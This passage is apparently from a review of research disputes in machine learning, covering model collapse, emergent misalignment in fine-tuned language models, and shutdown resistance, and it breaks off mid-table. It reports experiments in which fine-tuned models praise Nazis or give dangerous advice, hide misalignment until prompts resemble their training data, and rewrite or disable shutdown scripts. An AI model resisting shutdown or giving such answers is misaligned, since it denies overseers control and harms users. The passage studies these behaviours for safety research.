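Outsiders could investigate adversarial examples from the start, so secrecy cannot explain the long dispute, but openness did speed up criticism. Ilyas and colleagues published their altered datasets, and within three months of their paper other researchers had repeated the experiments, found exceptions and received a reply.

A more likely reason is that adversarial examples have several causes. Experimenters have produced them through overfitting in one artificial task and through superposition in another, and have shown that many of the usual ones contain patterns useful for classification. Each experiment is good evidence that a cause can operate, but none measures how much that cause contributes in an ordinary photograph classifier, where all of them may be present. An attacker will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the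 image, so removing one cause may only lead attackers to exploit another.

The success of the common test may also have reduced the pressure to agree on a cause. A developer who wants a more robust network can use adversarial training and check the leaderboard without choosing a theory. A better theory would matter more if it led to a defence that the others did not predict. The network that scored 71.07% still failed on more than a quarter of images, so such a defence could improve on it considerably.

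## Model collapse: a dispute prolonged by different definitions

Model collapse is a decline in generative models, which produce text or images, when each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. It differs from mode collapse, the repetitiveness of a single model such as text-davinci-002. Researchers largely agree on why model collapse can happen, but they have defined it in at least eight ways, and some have disagreed about whether the same graph showed a collapse. This is roughly the reverse of the dispute over adversarial examples, where researchers agree on how to measure the failure but disagree about its cause.

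### Church towers and jackrabbits

In May 2023, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked in *The Curse of Recursion* what would happen to future GPT models once earlier ones had written much of the text online. *Nature* published a later version in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The researchers distinguished two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare examples in the tails of the data. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

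Their main test with language models used OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation of the model on these predictions, then used its output to train the one after it. Every generated dataset was the same size.

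In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept none of the original articles after the first generation. In the other, each generation also trained on a random 10% of them. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the real articles better. Fine-tuning on those articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Without any original text, later generations did worse, though they still predicted the articles much better than the model had before fine-tuning. The researchers reported only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text.

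The published samples look much worse than these scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced.

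### A shrinking bell curve

The simplest example of collapse needs no neural network. Suppose some real data follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Draw $n$ samples, fit a normal distribution to them, draw $n$ new samples from the fit, and repeat. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average a little too small. After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is

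$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma^2.$$

| Rounds | Expected variance left, 100 samples per round | Expected variance left, 10,000 samples per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

Shumailov and colleagues removed this bias in their proof by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero because each round multiplies it by a random factor. A quantity that falls by half and then rises by half ends at 75% of its starting value, even though the two changes average out to zero. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant.

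Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$. They also studied a simple model of language in which each generation draws words at random according to their frequencies in the previous generation's text. A word that is missing from one generation cannot reappear in later ones. Their formula implies that a word used once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while a word used 100 times almost certainly survives. Rare words can therefore disappear long before the whole language collapses.

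### Replacing data or adding to it

All these calculations assume that each generation trains only on the output of the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that new text online adds to the old text instead of replacing it. They released this reply in April 2024, three months before the *Nature* paper appeared.

They proved their main result for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs. The first generation trains on $n$ real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation then supplies new answers, with fresh noise, for the next one to learn from. Earlier work had shown that if the new examples replace the old ones, the error of generation $k$ on real data is

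$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \times k.$$

The error grows without limit because every generation adds its own noise to what it inherited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that if the new examples join the old ones, the error is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

The examples added at generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data at that point, so their noise is scaled by $1/i$ and contributes $1/i^2$ to the squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if the data is replaced each time, but only about 1.63 times the original if it accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.645 times the original, no matter how many generations are added.

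The researchers then trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the stories accumulated, later generations did as well as the first or better. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the researchers tested the effect of quantity by replacing the old stories but letting the synthetic dataset grow to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra data cannot explain the whole difference.

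TinyStories is a strange choice of "real" data because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it. The experiment is still a fair test of what happens over successive generations, but it cannot show how well a model retains the variety of human writing. The results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers trained models on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

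Keeping all the data also requires ever larger training runs. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of staying level.

### When one per cent is too much

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, October 2024) reported that a dataset containing as little as 1% synthetic data could lead to collapse. The paper used a different criterion for collapse from the results on accumulation, which it seems to contradict. Developers normally expect a model to keep improving as they add data, and Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed if it stops improving, even if it never gets worse.

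They also studied linear regression. If a share $p$ of the $n$ training examples is synthetic, and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic examples differ from real ones, then for large datasets the error is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not depend on $n$, so it limits how low the error can go. Suppose $\sigma^2 d = 100$, $c^2 = 1$ and 1% of the data is synthetic, so the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, and the synthetic data raises the error by only 1%. With 100 million examples, the first term is 0.000001, and the total error is 101 times what it would be with only real data.

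The argument depends on $c^2$ staying fixed. If better generators produce more realistic data, the floor falls, and it would vanish if the synthetic data were perfect. The evidence from language models is also weaker than the theorem. Dohmatob and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on a mix of real and synthetic children's stories and found that moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but that was an extrapolation.

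### Eight definitions

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, March 2025) examined 28 earlier papers by hand and found eight definitions of collapse. Many papers used more than one, and many gave no explicit definition. The last column of the table applies each definition to the regression result for accumulated data.

| Definition | Collapse occurs when | Accumulated data in regression |
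|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic error | Error on real data rises sharply | Depends on the threshold |
| Any extra error | Error is higher than with real data alone | Yes |
| Unbounded error | Error grows without limit over generations | No |
| Changed scaling | Extra data no longer helps as real data would | Yes |
| Vanishing variance | Variety shrinks towards zero | Not measured |
| Lost or blurred modes | Whole types of example disappear or merge | Not measured |
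| Lost tails | Rare examples disappear | Not measured |
| Invented data | Models produce things that real data would not contain | Not measured |

The "yes" for changed scaling follows from the formula of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. By the tenth generation, the model has ten times as much data as the first one, but its error is 1.55 times as high. If all the data had been real, the error would have fallen to a tenth of the original. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that their method avoids collapse because the error has an upper limit. The same result counts as collapse under the criterion of Dohmatob and colleagues, and both descriptions are mathematically correct.

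Researchers have had this disagreement over a real experiment. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive generations of an image generator, StyleGAN2, partly on synthetic faces. By the fifth generation its error score had doubled, and then it levelled off. They called this collapse because they defined the term as any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an increase without limit, so they took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

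Definitions can also change within a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 preprint, the perplexity of the OPT-125m models rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This was not a collapse by several definitions, including the preprint's own description of late collapse, but Shumailov and colleagues called it one because later generations produced text that the first model never would have.

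Another ambiguity is whether to judge collapse by a typical run or by the average of many runs. In the corrected version of the bell-curve example, the average variance never changes, although the variance in each run goes to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, because nobody can afford to train a series of large language models many times and average the results. The paper acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition and proposes its own.

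Schaeffer and Kazdan had both worked on the case for accumulation, so they are not neutral. Anyone can check their finding about definitions against the papers, but their forecast depends more on their judgement, since they gave more weight to studies whose conditions they considered realistic. Other researchers have adopted the list. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, reproduces it in an appendix. The 2026 version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a more combative title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*.

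### What remains in dispute

Both sides accept that models deteriorate when each is trained only on its predecessors' output. Agreement on this came fairly quickly, with Gerstgrasser and colleagues confirming it within eleven months of the preprint. Both sides also accept that keeping real data helps. Shumailov and colleagues had found that keeping even 10% of the original text helped, and they concluded that developers should preserve access to human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare material to disappear and consider the loss of diversity a real problem.

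*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a paper at the same conference, accepts that models sometimes stabilise but argues that collapse threatens communities with little data of their own. A language with few speakers contributes little to a model's average error, so the model could become much worse at that language while its overall score barely changes.

The main disagreement is about how developers will obtain and use data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody is going to delete the internet, that leading companies have already stored large collections of human text, and that filters keep improving. These are good reasons to doubt the most catastrophic forecasts, which mostly depend on developers discarding the real data. But the share of human text may keep falling, and a company with a limited budget may train on only a sample of the available data. Training on such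 a sample produced a slow decline in the experiments by Kazdan and colleagues.

Recent theoretical papers add further conditions. *When Models Don’t Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain statistical assumptions. Without some of them, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2026) finds that retraining on synthetic data need not cause collapse if a person or a better model checks the data first, because the checker adds information that the original model lacked. The risk of collapse is therefore different for developers who generate and check their own training text than for those who collect it from the web without knowing who wrote it.

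*Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) still treats the amount of human data needed as an open question, and outsiders cannot easily answer it for closed models. Researchers have produced model collapse in experiments, but so far there is no clear public case of it in a widely used chatbot. That absence is evidence against a rapid, severe decline, but much weaker evidence against a gradual loss of rare knowledge, which ordinary tests might miss.

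### The version that spread

Popular accounts usually left out the assumption that developers discard their real data. *Scientific American* warned in 2023 that AI-generated text would eventually poison a model "even in small quantities", and in 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a comparison with inbreeding. The reply about accumulation was already public when the *Nature* paper came out that July. Schaeffer wrote soon afterwards, in *Comments on Shumailov et al.*, that journalists kept asking how humanity could avoid model collapse, a question that assumed the danger was real.

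Some coverage did include the qualification. The newsletter article *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* mentioned that 10% real data greatly reduced the decline, and judged that collapse was not a near-term risk. But the simpler story kept circulating, and findings from other papers became mixed into it. In April 2026, tianpan.co's *Synthetic Data Pipelines That Don't Collapse* credited the *Nature* study with showing measurable harm from one synthetic sample in 1,000. The study contains no such result, and in its language experiments roughly 90% or more of the later generations' training text was synthetic. The claim is closer to the one by Dohmatob and colleagues, but they meant that extra data would eventually stop helping.

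Researchers sometimes repeat the short version too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a survey from August 2026, defines collapse as performance that degrades over generations and then states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce it. That claim is well supported if collapse means a limit on improvement, but the experiments on accumulation are evidence against it as a general claim if collapse means that performance gets steadily worse.

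## Emergent misalignment: a fast explanation whose scope came into question

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values, as when a chatbot recommends a crime. Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025 and had a leading explanation by June. Later tests have confirmed the effect but raised doubts about how general it is, how to measure it and how much of it the explanation covers.

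### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still insecure, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests.

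The second control suggested that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues proposed that the users' request mattered because it gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code. They included this explanation in their first report, but had not yet looked for a mechanism inside the model.

In the best-known result, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better guide to how the model behaves on questions of this kind, because those questions weren't picked for their results. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before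 publication found the result highly unexpected. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

### The toxic persona

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published an explanation based on GPT-4o's internal activity. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of simpler parts. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

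$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is that feature's strength. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero at any one token, so each feature tends to respond to something specific. Researchers can then read the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model underlying GPT-4o. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity:

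$$h' = h + \alpha d_i.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The feature with the greatest effect on misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them less frequent. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

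These results suggest a simple explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because it makes those answers more probable. That persona also affects the model's other answers, so a model trained to write bad code starts recommending crimes too. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4o learned to give incorrect advice about car maintenance and then suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank.

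Steering is an intervention test, but it has limits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls it a "blunt instrument" that sometimes makes answers incoherent. Steering almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

The misalignment seemed easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* added that training on bad advice also weakens features linked to the model's usual role as an assistant. Restoring the most affected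 feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the models tested.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The persona account doesn't explain why a model learns something broader when it could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

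An earlier forum post, Turner and Soligo's *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives the details. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get a model that was bad only at medicine, the researchers had to penalise changes elsewhere. They trained it to minimise

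$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda D,$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual prediction error on the bad medical advice, $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on other subjects, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

A narrow solution therefore exists, but training does not reach it on its own. The general solution fitted the medical data better with a smaller change to the model, and random disturbances to the learned weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned. This is good evidence that training tends toward the general solution, because the same model had learned both.

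It is less clear why the general solution should fit *medical* examples better. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to recognise medical questions first and pays heavily for each one it misses. The prediction error for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the bad token a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.01 in the 5% it fails to recognise. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average error is worse:

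$$0.95 \times (-\ln 0.6) + 0.05 \times (-\ln 0.01) \approx 0.72.$$

A commenter objected that models are very good at telling when a question is medical, so such misses should be rare. The researchers had not tested the suggestion, and they also left open why pretraining gives models a convenient general representation of misalignment. OpenAI's account partly answers this, since models would learn such a representation from villains in the pretraining text. The two accounts fit together well, because OpenAI's identifies what fine-tuning strengthens and the researchers' explains why strengthening it is the easy option.

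### Unfiltered or misaligned?

An early objection was that training on insecure code might only have undone the model's safety training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. One critic pointed out that a GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests gave misaligned answers nearly as often as the insecure-code model on the questions fixed in advance (5.2% versus 5.7%).

Schreiber and Goldstein found that after training on insecure code, GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. If the objection were right, the model should have stopped refusing these requests. Its problem was giving harmful answers to harmless questions, rather than complying with harmful requests.

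Wang and colleagues gave a second reply by repeating their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7% for misalignment because of a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary version. This version had no filter to begin with, so removing a filter cannot be the whole explanation. The critic's comparison is still a good reason not to read much into rates of around 5%.

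Other critics accepted the results but disputed the name. They argued that the bad medical advice used for training and the test questions both involved someone asking for advice, so the misalignment might not have spread very far. Soligo replied that this depended on what "broad" and "emergent" mean, and counted moving from medical to non-medical questions as a change of domain. The similarity between training data and test questions later turned out to matter a good deal.

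### Which models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of how general the effect is. They first repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o. On the eight original questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 0.2% after training on secure code. The 7.5% rate is lower than the original 20%, but it confirms that the effect exists.

They then trained 12 open-weight models on each kind of code, usually twice with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 the most aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code.

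| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 billion | No significant harm | No significant harm |

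Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. Larger models tended to be more affected, but the correlation of 0.67 depends heavily on a few very large models and on an estimate of GPT-4o's size.

However, this rarity seems specific to insecure code, the dataset that made emergent misalignment famous but is apparently one of the weaker ways to produce it. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. That is partly to be expected, because reckless medical advice is close to the harms that their sentences test for. But other researchers have found the effect in small models using the original questions. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.

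The study's title refers to its second claim, about timing. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy with no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task, so a developer could stop training there and lose little task performance. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate copies OpenAI does not release, they reduced the size of the training steps instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

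"Overtrained" is slightly misleading because each model saw its training examples only once. Here the term can only mean training that continues after the model has mostly learned the task. The pattern also failed for medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier and stopping early never prevented it without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. The timing result therefore narrows the explanation for insecure code, where a model can learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned, but it does not show that overtraining causes emergent misalignment in general.

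### Cures that depend on the test

OpenAI's finding that a few examples could restore alignment also came under scrutiny. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one open-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to restore alignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened the safe answers to match, the second round made the model misaligned again.

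Answer length was a confound, and Rao and colleagues conclude that it explained most of the apparent rapid re-alignment. Despite their paper's title, they reproduced emergent misalignment and state that their results do not imply it is absent. Their evidence concerns how long re-alignment lasts and comes from a single model. It is a good reason to check answer length in other re-alignment experiments, including OpenAI's.

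A more common proposed defence is to mix harmless examples into the training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that this consistently reduced misalignment, but Turner and Soligo's model became misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a study for ICML 2026, investigated such disagreements using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It traced much of the disagreement to the standard test questions, which are short. Making them longer substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment, so two teams could report different success rates for the same defence because one used longer questions.

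More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the standard questions and still be misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code examples, the rate was 25%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

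Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was safe. The model gave normal answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt has something in common with the bad training data.

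Training on harmless data afterwards helped more. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. The training had greatly reduced the misalignment but not eliminated it.

Another defence, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is malicious. The model is then meant to behave well once the instruction is removed. Models trained this way behaved well on the standard questions, but harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) has since found that instructions bring it back more strongly when the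 internal activity they produce more closely resembles that of the original instruction.

These experiments also changed the interpretation of one of the original controls, in which users requested insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, seemed unharmed by training on such code. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. An innocent reason for the code may therefore limit where misalignment appears, at least in some models, without preventing it.

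*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. It found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

### Where the personas come from

OpenAI had found the toxic persona in GPT-4o, a closed model, using an autoencoder trained on the model's internal activations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of features as in GPT-4o, including ones for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk a chatbot into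 an "evil" mode.

Steering one feature in the largest model made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. As a control, the researchers steered features chosen at random from those that had shifted most in three of the models, and these almost never caused coherent misalignment. Weakening the harmful features could also bring misaligned models close to normal. But the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at reversing it, and in two of the models the strongest one failed to reverse it across subjects. A feature that can produce the behaviour may therefore not be the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

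Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. They found villains, stories of domination and control, and cynical opinion pieces, as the persona account predicts. The search could not show that the models had learned these features from such pages. The developers had not published their pretraining data, so the researchers searched a public collection instead, and they could not afford to repeat pretraining without those pages.

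Fine-tuning on the pages was mostly not enough to cause misalignment. When the researchers trained models on the human-written pages, with a matching question added to each, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in the 4.6% case almost a third of answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, training on them raised the misalignment rate to as much as 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random pages produced only 4.0% in the same model. These results support the persona account, since the subject matter contributes to misalignment, but they add the condition that something about the format or the machine-written style matters too.

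### The challenge to the persona account

The most direct challenge, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026), argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. The researchers took 822 user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured the cosine distance between the original model's activity on each prompt and its average activity on the bad training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

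To test the effect of format, Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content. Misalignment fell when advice became code and rose when code became advice, and the difference averaged 52.5%. The critics who had thought bad advice was too similar to the test questions were partly right.

Another experiment challenges the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction. Soligo and colleagues had found such a direction across their own datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction reduced the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Models trained on similar datasets may share a direction, but it does not extend to all datasets.

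Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. Only the fine-tuned models consistently behaved worse on prompts near the training data. This is strong evidence against the view that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character in every situation. It is weaker evidence against persona features, because fine-tuning might strengthen a persona more in some situations than in others. Dubiński and colleagues suggest this when they describe models as learning "conditional personas", and their fishing-trip results fit both descriptions.

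### A narrowing

OpenAI published its explanation about four months after the first report, which is fast for a claim about a mechanism. Specialists may never have treated it as settled. Li and colleagues call it popular, and Vetter and colleagues call it a leading account but also write that the mechanism remains poorly understood. There was at most a partial consensus, which lasted about 14 months before Li and colleagues challenged the explanation directly.

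None of the 2026 studies overturned the observation, and several teams reproduced it, including those whose papers had the most sceptical titles. Researchers have, however, qualified the claim that almost any narrow bad training makes a model broadly malicious. The outcome depends on the model, the subject and format of the data, and the prompt. The standard questions can exaggerate the problem because they were chosen for striking answers, or miss it because they rarely resemble the bad training data.

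The persona explanation has narrowed as well. Steering experiments in five models, four of them open to outsiders, support the claim that persona-like features can cause and suppress the behaviour. Little evidence still supports the broader claim that one evil persona accounts for every case. Overturning the narrower claim would require evidence that these features are a side effect. For example, researchers could prevent the features from strengthening during fine-tuning and find that models become just as misaligned on every kind of prompt.

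## Shutdown resistance: self-preservation or unclear instructions

Shutdown resistance occurs when an AI model interferes with an attempt to switch it off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, reported it in mid-2025, and a team at Google DeepMind soon blamed unclear instructions. By 2026 neither group thought a drive to survive was the main cause. They still disagreed about whether the models had misunderstood their instructions or disregarded them, and other researchers disagreed about whether the difference mattered.

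### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) had each model request maths problems one at a time by running a command. After a warning that they would be shut down, some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 trials.

When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Critics pointed out that this instruction conflicted with the one to finish the problems, so Palisade tried stricter wordings. OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 47% of trials when told to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

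The journal version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) summarises the main rates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message asked them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message specified that the request applied even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority "over literally any other instruction".

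Schlatter and colleagues also report that models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes that figure to Grok 4, whose rate had risen from 93%. The 97% probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt, where models obeyed it less often than in the user's message. That difference surprised the researchers because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'.

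Palisade Research later put a language model in charge of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room that contained a shutdown button. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that the model sometimes acted to prevent shutdown after seeing someone press the button, for example by changing the robot's code. It did so in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

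Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the rates when the instruction was in the user's message, but it fits less well with Palisade's earlier result for codex-mini.

### What Google DeepMind changed

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team built the experiment from Palisade's published transcripts and counted the model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Saving its answers first counted as a failure. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per condition.

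| Condition | Immediate compliance | Question it was meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
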